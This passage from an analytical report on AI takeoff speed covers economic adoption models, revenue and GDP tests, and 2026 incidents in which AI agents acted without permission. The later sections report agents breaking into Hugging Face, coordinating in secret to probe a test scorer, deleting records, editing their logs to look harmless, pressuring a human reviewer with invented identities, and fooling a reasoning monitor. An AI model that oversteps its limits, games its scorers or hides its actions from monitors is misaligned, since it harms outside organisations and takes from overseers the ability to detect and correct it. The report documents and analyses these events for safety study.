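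Weaker AI systems create value only after a firm has changed its procedures and connected the systems to its other software. Aschenbrenner thinks this may take longer than the technical work of building a drop-in AI worker. If so, firms would still be making poor use of the weaker systems when the drop-in worker arrived. Because the drop-in worker would need little preparation, the value firms got from AI could rise in a "somewhat discontinuous" way.

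Firms that expect better AI may delay using the current version, which makes the later change larger. Suppose a firm must spend $60,000 to redesign a job around today's AI, which would then save $20,000 a year. The firm would need three years to recover its money, so if its managers expect a drop-in worker in two years, they will do better to wait. If the drop-in worker then costs $5,000 to set up and saves $50,000 a year, it pays for itself in about five weeks.

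Christiano would expect the cost of setting up AI to fall with each new system, so that more firms would find it worthwhile each year. The disagreement is about whether AI that can work only partly on its own still provides part of the benefit of fully independent AI. An assistant that can finish 80 percent of a project may save little if an employee has to read everything it did before completing the rest. But if it can finish some projects completely and reliably, firms can hand those over first, and adoption will be more gradual.

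*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) compares test results from early 2026 in which AI did much better on separate tasks than on whole projects. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks that take people about seven hours on average, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as equal to or better than a professional's 83 percent of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects that take people several days, the best system tested by March completed only about 4 percent to a professional standard. Newer systems may do much better, but the comparison shows why firms might find AI useful for many tasks and still be unable to give it a whole job.

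Tawil also gives reasons to doubt that an AI could simply be dropped into a job. A new employee learns from corrections and gradually picks up how a particular office works, whereas current models don't update themselves from what users tell them. Also, if a system makes a serious mistake in one case out of a hundred and nobody knows which one, a person may have to check all hundred. A small gain in accuracy would therefore save a lot of labour if it made this checking unnecessary.

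### When AI becomes cheaper than an employee

Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, work out when a cost-cutting firm would replace an employee who does a job that AI can also do. They compare what each costs, including an allowance for things that might go wrong. The firm chooses AI if:

*C*(AI) + *λR*(AI) < *C*(human) + *λR*(human)

Here *C* is the yearly cost, *R* is the risk expressed in dollars and *λ* is the weight the firm gives to risk. For a person, the risk includes mistakes and absence. For AI, it includes unreliability, legal trouble and damage to the firm's reputation.

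Their example is a professional services firm with 256 analysts and a *λ* of 1.5. It pays $500,000 to adapt an AI system to its work, or about $1,950 per analyst job, plus $8,000 a year per job to run it.

| Yearly cost of one job | Analyst | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Basic cost | $70,000 | $9,950 |
| Extra cost of skill or ability | $24,000 | $1,000 |
| Allowance for risk (1.5 × *R*) | $7,500 | $30,000 |
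| Total | $101,500 | $40,950 |

AI is much cheaper here, even though the firm allows four times as much for its risks. An analyst would have to accept about $33,000 a year instead of $94,000 to match AI's cost.

A gradual fall in AI's cost can produce an abrupt change under this rule. Suppose the AI's total cost starts at $120,000 and falls by $5,000 a year. After three years it is $105,000 and the firm still employs all 256 analysts, but a year later it reaches $100,000 and the firm replaces them all.

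A small change in the law can have the same effect, because even a law that permits AI can hold it back by making mistakes expensive. If the AI's risks came to $65,000, its total cost would be $108,450 and the analysts would keep their jobs. If clearer liability rules reduced those risks to $60,000, the total would be $100,950 and the firm would replace the analysts. Banerjee and Singh therefore predict bursts of adoption when regulators certify AI systems.

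The abruptness comes partly from how they set up the problem. They acknowledge that replacement could be gradual if costs did not add up so simply, or if the firm had to keep some people for other reasons. Their basic rule also leaves out the cost of switching. If dismissing an analyst cost a year's pay, the firm in the table would need about 19 months to recover that cost. Notice periods, union agreements and long supplier contracts would spread the change over more time.

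Firms also differ, which makes total adoption more gradual, as it did with farmers and reapers. If every firm had to pay its own $500,000, AI and people would cost the same at a firm with eight analysts, and a smaller firm would keep its staff. This difference would shrink if a software company paid for the work once and sold the result to everyone. Thousands of firms might then face nearly the same price on the same day, although their wages and contracts would still vary.

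The figures for AI's running costs and risks are assumed, not measured at a firm that replaced its analysts. More importantly, the calculation assumes that the AI can do the whole job. The rule therefore explains why replacement could be sudden once such an AI exists, but it isn't evidence that one will exist soon.

### What unauthorised action would add

An AI that could act without permission could begin at once, without waiting for people to agree. Even in an emergency, the first American authorisation of a Covid-19 vaccine took eleven months, and California took three years to write rules for ride-hailing. Such an AI would still need time for physical work, as the vaccine makers did.

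An AI that broke rules could also affect more of society at once. An emergency authorisation covers one product in one country, and an employer's decision covers one workforce. For lawful changes to add up to a jump in world output, many governments and firms would have to act within a short period, which they might do if they all faced the same crisis or could buy the same drop-in AI worker. An AI that could get past one owner's controls might be able to get past many other owners' controls without any of them choosing to change.

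The greatest difference is that if an AI hid what it was doing or prevented people from shutting it down, there might be no human decision left to reverse. When people make the decisions, somebody has the authority to correct them. In April 2021 American regulators paused Janssen's vaccine for ten days to investigate rare blood clots. A court could order Napster to block songs, and New York could limit the number of ride-hailing cars. A firm that regrets replacing its analysts can try to hire them back. These corrections are often late or incomplete, and file-sharing continued to spread after Napster closed.

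A boom or a wave of layoffs could therefore arrive suddenly even if every AI system stayed under its owner's control. Yudkowsky's forecast of a sudden and permanent loss of human control depends much more on an AI acting without permission.

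## Would economic figures show a jump coming?

Economic statistics might not show a sudden loss of human control coming. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces, is a poor guide to when AI will become dangerous and how abruptly that will happen. One of the ideas he criticizes is Christiano's doubling test.

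### Losing control before output grows

Kokotajlo wants to predict the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He expects it to be a period of declining influence more than a single day, and it could come years before any visible disaster.

Output accelerates only after someone builds AI that can speed up the economy and firms put it to use. The point of no return also requires an AI with certain abilities and time for it to act, but those abilities and that delay may differ. Suppose AI that could transform industry appears this year but takes six years to spread, while AI that could win political control appears in three years and needs only one more to succeed. People would then lose control in year four, two years before growth picked up.

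Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the political delay could be shorter. To transform the economy, firms have to design products, build factories and compete with established rivals, but political power can change hands faster. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run is far too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might pay that much for an adviser who could outwit its opponents. And if only a small group of researchers were warning that an AI was unsafe, it could win without governing, by persuading officials to ignore them.

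In other scenarios he describes, people do most of the damage. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI secret, so that it never raised measured output. AI-written propaganda might leave the public unable to agree on what to do about AI. Or somebody might use AI to cause a catastrophe, which could be easier than speeding up world economic growth.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. But world output was still close to the trend it had followed since antiquity, and its growth did not really pick up until about 1850. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Against GDP as a Metric for Timelines and Takeoff Speeds* replied that growth was already rising by 1700. The commenter estimated that world population was growing by 0.18 percent a year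 by then, twice the earlier rate, and by 0.41 percent by 1820. Kokotajlo conceded that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world GDP, because growth will probably accelerate in a few countries first. He also warns against relying heavily on the comparison with colonialism.

The same reasoning applies to takeoff speed. Kokotajlo would call a takeoff slow if smaller failures gave warning, many different AI systems and projects existed, the public was alarmed, and the world was already changing quickly. All of that could happen before new products had spread, and growth might then go from 3 percent a year to 300 percent without a period of 30 percent growth in between. Conversely, a government project might suddenly produce a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It could gain power quickly but be too expensive to change the economy much for years,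 so the takeoff would still be slow by Christiano's test, which measures output.

Kokotajlo shows only that humans could lose control of AI without a warning in the output figures, and he accepts that growth might accelerate years before the point of no return. Christiano told Kokotajlo that he still expects growth to accelerate first. AI products take much less time to develop than earlier products did, so he thinks firms will be able to deploy and profit from each generation before a much better one arrives.

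### What output is good for

GDP is most useful for checking claims that AI has already changed the economy, or soon will. It covers every industry and weights each product by what people pay for it, so an impressive demonstration adds nothing unless it leads to sales. The statisticians who compile it don't work for AI companies. The figures also go back far enough to establish a trend, which is needed to identify a sudden jump.

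Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, and calls this probably too low. Spread evenly over the six years from 2026, that would be $3.75 trillion a year, or about 3 percent of 2025 world output, which was $118 trillion. If AI adds that much, national accounts should eventually show it.

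Smaller effects are harder to find. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reviews forecasts that differ more than tenfold. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity by less than 0.66 percent over ten years, or under 0.07 percentage points a year. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani expect a 7 percent gain in world output over the same period, or about 0.7 points a year. Ordinary revisions to a single quarter's growth can be larger than either yearly figure.

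GDP also misses some of AI's benefits. Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz, cited by Fruits and Stout, argue that national accounts may overlook better quality and saved time. If a free chatbot spares someone an evening of paperwork, that person is better off but GDP may not change. The productivity J-curve, in which firms reorganise before they benefit, also hides some early gains.

### Christiano's revenue test

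In a 2023 online discussion, Christiano proposed tracking the yearly revenue of general AI systems, which should rise earlier than output. If takeoff is slow, he expects this revenue to reach tens of trillions of dollars in the years before explosive growth. It should reach less if takeoff is fast, but people who expect a fast takeoff rarely say how much less. He supposed that on their view it could reach anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each tenfold range equally likely.

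That range contains six tenfold steps. When revenue reaches $1 billion, it has passed two of them, so a third of the outcomes possible under the fast view have not happened. The slow view predicted that revenue would get at least that far, so the evidence favours it by 1 to 2/3, or a factor of 1.5. The last column below shows how somebody who began by thinking the two views equally likely would update their beliefs.

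| Yearly AI revenue reached | Share of the fast view's range already passed | Factor in favour of slow takeoff | Remaining chance of fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | none | 1 | 50% |
| $1 billion | 1/3 | 1.5 | 40% |
| $10 billion | 1/2 | 2 | 33% |
| $100 billion | 2/3 | 3 | 25% |
| $1 trillion | 5/6 | 6 | 14% |

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a fast takeoff, objected that Christiano had wrongly attributed this prediction to him. Byrnes thinks AGI will need methods that today's language models lack, so his view of AGI implies nothing about how much money those models will make. He also thought it had long been obvious that ordinary AI could earn more than $1 billion a year, because the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion.

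Christiano argued that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must expect AI's earlier impact to stop growing at some level, since otherwise AI would transform the world before AGI arrived. He asked why it should stop at $1 trillion and not at $10 trillion. But he conceded that someone could consider only that last step improbable, in which case revenue of $100 billion would not be evidence to them either way.

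The result depends heavily on the assumed range. If the fast view had always allowed for revenue between $1 billion and $100 trillion, reaching $100 billion would favour slow takeoff by a factor of only 1.7. Christiano accepts that the test is also one-sided, because rising revenue can count against a fast takeoff but only the takeoff itself can count for it. Similarly, if one person says the world will end on a fixed date and another says it could end at any time before then, each uneventful day counts against the second person's view.

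He also said the test would not apply to someone who expects AGI within a few years and so thinks earlier AI won't have time to earn trillions.

### From $1 billion to $100 billion

Christiano guessed that general AI systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023 and $10 billion two or three years later. He thought the technology of the time could eventually earn $10 billion to $100 billion a year without further progress or any change in regulation.

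Anthropic and OpenAI alone have now reached the top of that range. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the three months to September 2026. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's was $10 billion in the same quarter.

| Company | Revenue, July to September 2026 | Yearly pace | Where the figure comes from |
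|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17 billion | $68 billion | The company's listing documents. Quarterly figures of this kind are normally unaudited |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | $40 billion | One unnamed person. OpenAI declined to comment |
| Total | $27 billion | $108 billion | The two companies have calculated revenue differently |

A higher figure for OpenAI is hard to reconcile with this one. In late September Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put the company's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion, or about $5.8 billion a month. If OpenAI's revenue was that high in September, it was only $4.2 billion for July and August together, less than in two average months of the previous quarter. Recurring revenue may include contracts that customers had signed but not yet paid for, so the quarterly figure is safer to use.

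On Christiano's assumptions, the two companies' combined annualised revenue of $108 billion favours slow takeoff by a factor of about three. Total revenue from general AI is higher, because other companies sell it too, but $108 billion is only about 0.09 percent of world output. Both companies' revenue grew by nearly half in the third quarter. At that rate, their combined revenue would reach $10 trillion a year in about three years, but Anthropic's quarterly growth has already slowed from more than 140 percent in the second quarter to about 47 percent in the third.

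Anthropic's revenue has grown very quickly, but without a sudden jump. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) gives yearly revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Each figure is roughly ten times the last, and revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times higher than in the same period of 2025. Extending the trend from 2023 would have approximately predicted this growth.

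The revenue also came after heavy spending, and Christiano would have been astonished if it had come without it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and earned $16.3 billion in revenue. After its other costs, it made an operating loss of $693 million.

Spending on a single AGI project may also be close to Yudkowsky's $50 billion mark. Anthropic has $70.7 billion of purchase commitments and leases due in the year to September 2027, nearly all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Much of that computing will serve customers instead of training new models, so it may not count as spending on a single project. Still, the spending is close enough to be mild evidence for Christiano by Yudkowsky's own standard.

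Revenue can also miss AI's effects. Christiano thought that spending might be a more reliable measure, because companies can use AI internally without selling it. At Anthropic, for example, Mint reports that Claude models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. None of this work appears directly as revenue. Over the last year, revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million, a little less than fivefold. The periods don't match exactly, but revenue per employee clearly grew much less than code per engineer, and some of that growth would have come from fast-growing demand anyway.

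### Use, productivity and output

Many people and firms use AI, though often lightly. Fruits and Stout cite a survey in which 35.9 percent of American workers used generative AI by December 2025. The US Census Bureau, which surveys a rotating sample of about 1.2 million businesses, asked whether they had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. The share that said yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to nearly 10 percent in August 2025. The Bureau later widened the question to cover any business function, so newer figures aren't comparable with these.

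*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each generated at least $100,000 in revenue for Anthropic in the year to September 2026. This shows how widely AI has spread among large firms, but it is weak evidence of how much they depend on it, because many of them pay one experienced programmer more than $100,000.

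In experiments, AI has produced large gains on particular tasks. In one study that Fruits and Stout describe, customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour. In three field experiments with nearly 5,000 software developers, those with an AI tool completed 26 percent more tasks a week. Wider effects are harder to see. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of ChatGPT use in 11 Danish occupations to official records and found essentially no effect on earnings or hours through 2024. In a survey of small and medium-sized firms in seven countries, 83 percent of those using generative AI reported no change in staff numbers.

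Young workers may be an exception. A study of American payroll data found that after ChatGPT's release, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI fell about 16 percent relative to trend, while employment of more senior workers held steady. The drop is substantial for that group but too small to show in national totals.

American productivity growth has sped up, but the change began before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Output per hour outside farming has risen by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but over the year to that quarter it grew by 2.1 percent, slightly below the average since late 2019.

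In the same release, labour's share of output was 53.0 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947. One would expect the share to fall if AI were replacing workers, but also if profits rose for other reasons.

American economic growth has recently looked stronger. The economy grew by 2.1 percent in 2025, according to MFD.RU's *ВВП США в III квартале вырос на 4.3%* (2026), and at annual rates of 2.1 and 2.2 percent in the first two quarters of 2026. In November the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put third-quarter growth at 4.3 percent. The average for the three quarters is about 2.9 percent, which is good but far below the rate needed to double output in four years.

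The third-quarter figure may also change when the bureau publishes its third estimate on 23 December. The bureau has already raised its first estimate of 3.4 percent to 4.3 percent, and The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) attributes the revision largely to new estimates of software prices. When firms spend $110 on software, statisticians count $100 of real investment if they think prices have risen by 10 percent, and $110 if they think prices haven't risen.

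Spending on AI can raise GDP before AI makes anyone more productive, because new data centres and software count as investment. A quarter of strong GDP growth could therefore reflect expectations about AI as much as its results.

### Which results separate the views?

Output near its trend is little help in choosing between the views, because proponents of all of them expected it. Even Christiano expects AI to have a large effect on total output only when explosive growth is fairly close and AI revenue is already in the trillions.

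Revenue is more informative. Its growth from about $1 billion to more than $100 billion a year is what Christiano expected, and it counts against anyone who thought AI would earn little before AGI. It counts less against Yudkowsky, who had allowed for a $100 billion industry in lightly regulated products. Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that firms may buy a technology long before they reorganise around it. But if revenue keeps growing several-fold a year, it will be hard to believe that customers are only experimenting.

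The growth also weakens the claim that regulation keeps AI's effects small, since two companies reached this scale mostly under existing rules. It is less informative about medicine, housing and transport, where those rules are strictest.

| Possible result | Gradual diffusion | Christiano's slow takeoff | Yudkowsky's permission argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue levels off at a few hundred billion dollars | Fits well | Counts against it, unless growth resumes | Fits |
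| AI revenue reaches trillions while output stays near trend | Fits if firms are slow to benefit | Fits for a short time | Fits less well the larger revenue becomes |
| AI revenue reaches trillions and growth passes 10 percent a year | Counts strongly against it | Fits well | Counts against it, though he thinks a catastrophe could still follow |

The forecasts for jobs may diverge sooner. Tawil quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. A 16 percent relative fall in employment among young workers in the most exposed jobs is far smaller. If that were still the largest effect in 2030, the gradual view would look much more plausible.

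### Would financial markets give warning?

Investors try to anticipate change, so prices might move before output does. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if markets expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow and spend now. People who expect AI to kill them soon also have less reason to save. Less saving and more borrowing both push interest rates up.

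A standard approximation in economics is:

*r* = *i* + *cg* + *x*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *i* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of their spending, *c* measures how quickly extra spending loses its value to them, and *x* is the yearly chance of extinction. Suppose *i* is 1 percent and *c* is 1. With expected growth of 2 percent and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3 percent. If expected growth is 30 percent instead, the rate is 31 percent. With 2 percent growth and a 5 percent yearly risk of extinction, it is 8 percent.

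A rise in long-term real interest rates could in principle warn of the extinction that Yudkowsky predicts, but rates would also rise if investors expected a boom. The timing would be easier to infer, because a change that investors expected in 20 years would affect the rate on 30-year bonds but not on ten-year bonds. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that long-term real rates were low in early 2023, and concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years.

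Critics doubt that investors know enough for this to be reassuring. Someone who expects extinction can't profit afterwards from being right, and can gain beforehand only by borrowing to spend more. Few people can borrow enough to move the price of government bonds. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, which would push interest rates down. Ageing populations, government borrowing and central banks also affect rates, so the effect of AI is hard to isolate.

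Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI news by studying American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple version of the theory, this means investors came to expect slower growth or thought that extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. Either investors found the new models less dramatic than they had feared or hoped, or yields respond to AI news in ways the theory leaves out.

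Bond yields were rising in late October 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, but this isn't clear evidence that investors had changed their minds about AI. Inflation raises yields too, and US consumer prices were 3.8 percent higher that month than a year earlier. Technology companies were also borrowing heavily to build data centres, which can raise yields even if the investment later disappoints.

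Share prices reflect expectations about AI more directly, but they change too quickly to be a dependable warning. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October, after it disclosed some of its finances. Share prices also reflect only the profits investors expect to collect. They might rise before a boom, but they would not necessarily fall before an AI seized control. If the AI had been hiding its abilities, investors would know no more about them than its developers did.

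## What do unauthorised actions by AI systems show about a threshold?

In 2026 several organisations reported that AI systems had entered other people's computers without permission. These cases offer a first chance to check whether the effects of such actions grow gradually or appear all at once.

### Three organisations' reports

In July, agents running on OpenAI's computers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software, with some safeguards turned off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that the company did not intend to release.

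METR, an outside group that tests AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI for six days. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Most already had the answer they needed but had wrongly concluded that the scorer would reject it, so the intrusion did not raise their scores.

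OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems in six of 141,006 test runs. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced a third set of cases in August. Its *Incident Report* covers a security task that AISI ran 122 times with seven models in late July. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape, but it had not permitted them to target outsiders.

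The table summarises the organisations' own accounts, including OpenAI's technical report and Anthropic's later corrections.

| Where the agents ran | Who was affected | Known harm | Time to discovery | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, where agents ran code on 41 servers, and customers of at least two other services | Agents took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories | OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in began | The tests, then all training and use of the research model |
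| Anthropic | Three organisations at first, and others in a fourth case; 15 systems ran harmful code | Models took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records | About three months for a case in April, and seven for one in January | All cybersecurity tests, and some training for several weeks |
| AISI | The people and organisations targeted by the 19 actions | None found | Up to three days | All related tests, within about an hour of the alert |

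OpenAI's response went beyond the model involved. It paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Anthropic later resumed most of the training it had paused, but OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that some high-risk training environments stayed closed until staff had reviewed them or improved the monitoring.

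### Corrections and later cases

Anthropic's first search missed a case from January that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Muncaster (2026) reported the case on 10 September in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as severe as these four.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' aims, because the models' output expressed a belief that they were in a simulation. Its researchers later replayed parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger signs that the targets were real. The model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased and its behaviour as reckless.

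In July Anthropic was encouraged that its newest model had stopped an attack by itself once it recognised that the target was real. But in most replays of that case the model continued the attack, so the original result may have been luck.

More cases at OpenAI came to light in November, when California's attorney general sued the company. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the attorney general alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. The figure of 80 is not a count of successful attacks, and no court has yet tested the allegations. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and says every large developer faces such risks.

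One of the alleged incidents affected RubyGems, a public software library. HCC's *Californie klaagt OpenAI aan na reeks cyberincidenten met AI-agenten* describes agents uploading thousands of packages, straining the site until its administrators temporarily suspended new registrations.

### By degrees or at once?

The unauthorised actions by AI agents at OpenAI escalated gradually over about two months. On 8 May an agent in a training run could not open the files it needed for a spreadsheet task, and it tried and failed to reach the internet. Later that month agents began leaving messages for one another and got online. In late June they gained administrator control of some internal software, and on 4 July their activity crashed it. A week later they entered Hugging Face's systems.

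The last stage looks like a jump when measured in hours. On the evening of 8 July, one agent opened the main channel used in the attack. More than 50 others were using it within a few hours, and about 700 were taking part by the afternoon of 11 July. The rise was steep partly because OpenAI started large new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. The agents were not paying for copies of themselves, and much of the activity ended when their test runs did.

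This sequence favours Christiano's view that weaker versions of a danger come first. A system that could break into one company appeared before any that could escape human control altogether, and it made obvious mistakes. People also responded, as gradualists would expect.

But OpenAI did not make good use of the two months of warning that gradual change gave it, and it failed to prevent the intrusion. In late May a team saw some of the agents' messages and unapproved internet use. On 27 June an alert led staff to a test in which agents were communicating and moving through the network, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI fixed several weaknesses after the crash and restarted its security tests on 7 July, the day before agents got out again.

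Yudkowsky had doubted that people would respond adequately to early failures. Two of the largest developers did pause, but for weeks rather than years. The complaint against OpenAI describes another escape on 20 September, after the company had strengthened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected it within minutes, but the training run continued for about two more hours. If the account is right, detection had become much faster, but containment was still unreliable.

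### Which premises do the cases touch?

The cases support one premise of the jump argument, that some AI will be able to act without approval. AI systems can already get past one kind of permission barrier, the need for a computer owner's consent.

Unauthorised actions by AI systems count against the premise that all limits give way together once a threshold is crossed, because each barrier had to be overcome separately. An agent in AISI's tests tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, but that person refused. Mythos 5 tried several ways to obtain money for a phone number and failed. Agents that entered Hugging Face gained wide access to some systems but met refusals in others.

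The incidents provide no evidence about whether laws keep AI's economic effects small, because none of the agents did anything that the law had been preventing firms from doing profitably, such as building a house or selling a medicine.

These actions also do not test the decision threshold, at which an AI would judge that breaking a rule was worth the risk. Yudkowsky's AI waits until it is almost certain of success, whereas these agents tried approaches that were unlikely to work on tasks they could not otherwise complete. Before the intrusion, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercises they were given.

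So an AI can act without permission just because it persists with a badly designed task, even if it has no secret long-term plan. That makes early, visible failures more likely than Yudkowsky's scenario suggests, at least among systems like today's.

A model's tendency to break rules also doesn't have to rise with its ability. Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 case and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 percent. The models' output always correctly identified the environment as simulated before they acted, so these rates may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

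### The cases nobody has found

The public record contains only the incidents that somebody detected and disclosed. The two organisations that Anthropic contacted first had not noticed a model in their systems. Hugging Face noticed the attack on it and could tell that an AI had carried it out, but did not know whose AI it was.

Clumsy intrusions are easier to find than skilful ones, so they will be overrepresented among known cases. Suppose AI systems carry out 100 clumsy intrusions and 20 skilful ones in a year, and people detect 80 percent of the clumsy ones and 5 percent of the skilful ones. The record would contain 80 clumsy cases and one skilful case. If the number of skilful intrusions rose fivefold the next year, people would detect only five at the same rate, so a dangerous trend could look like a few oddities.

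Some agents already try to hide what they have done. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face case had looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, because they thought the scorer would read those records. They succeeded on a small scale in about 7 percent of the records METR evaluated. In AISI's most serious case, somebody challenged the agent, and it then edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anthropic found no attempts at concealment in its own cases, but one type of monitor it tested afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor was an AI that read the model's reasoning, and it accepted the claim that nothing was real.

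Better searching will also uncover more old cases, which could make the problem seem to grow faster than it does. In September, Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents.

However, these figures probably greatly overstate the risk of ordinary use. Most of the known cases come from exercises in which a model was told to attack something, with the usual safeguards off, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. But the problem also appeared in the spreadsheet task in May, which wasn't a security exercise.

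Detection bias affects the record of preparation more than the record of damage, because people would notice a failed power grid but could miss a stolen password for months. The record is therefore good evidence that no AI acting without permission has yet done great damage, but much weaker evidence that none has gained access it could use later.

### How far from a national emergency?

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, sort losses of control by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop). They define three grades:

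- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though still possible, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

They compared 12 scenarios from earlier literature, using economic cost as a stand-in for both severity and persistence. They separated deviation from the higher grades with a threshold from the US government's Strategic National Risk Assessment, which lists events serious enough to test the whole country. The 2011 assessment set that threshold at $100 million in direct losses for hurricanes, floods and earthquakes.

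The Hugging Face intrusion cost far less than this, by a rough estimate. According to HCC, the California complaint says that the company's whole security team spent two weeks on the response. Nobody has published the cost, but if the team had 50 people who each cost $10,000 a week, their time came to $1 million, or 1 percent of the threshold. Outside investigators, rebuilt servers and losses elsewhere could raise the total to $10 million, which is still only a tenth of the threshold. Even if all 80 alleged incidents had cost $1 million each, which is very unlikely, the total would be $80 million.

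By this method, every known case counts as a deviation. Including the cost of delays to the developers' training could raise the total considerably, but that would measure how seriously the developers took the incidents more than how much damage the agents did.

The cost of repairing the damage from an event is a poor guide to how close it came to something worse. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a group of computers that OpenAI used for research. The repairs were cheap by national standards, but such access would be very valuable to an AI trying to avoid human control. Stix and colleagues also caution that their scales are arbitrary and the boundaries between grades are inexact.

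On one account, vulnerability would build up as people give AI systems more access and use them for more important work, such as running infrastructure or weapons. At some point the systems would have enough access to cause a loss of control, and a single malfunction or a conflict between their aims and ours could trigger it. The harm would then arrive suddenly, even though the danger had grown gradually. A long run of minor incidents would be compatible with this account.

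### Kapoor and Narayanan on resilience

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that slow adoption limits AI's effects on jobs but not the harm an attacker can do, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. They say safety depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

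The main example is computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites. Companies responded by improving their browsers and operating systems, repairing faults faster and paying people to report weaknesses. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Software that finds such weaknesses has outperformed people for years and is free to download, but defenders have benefited from it because they know their own systems better than outsiders do.

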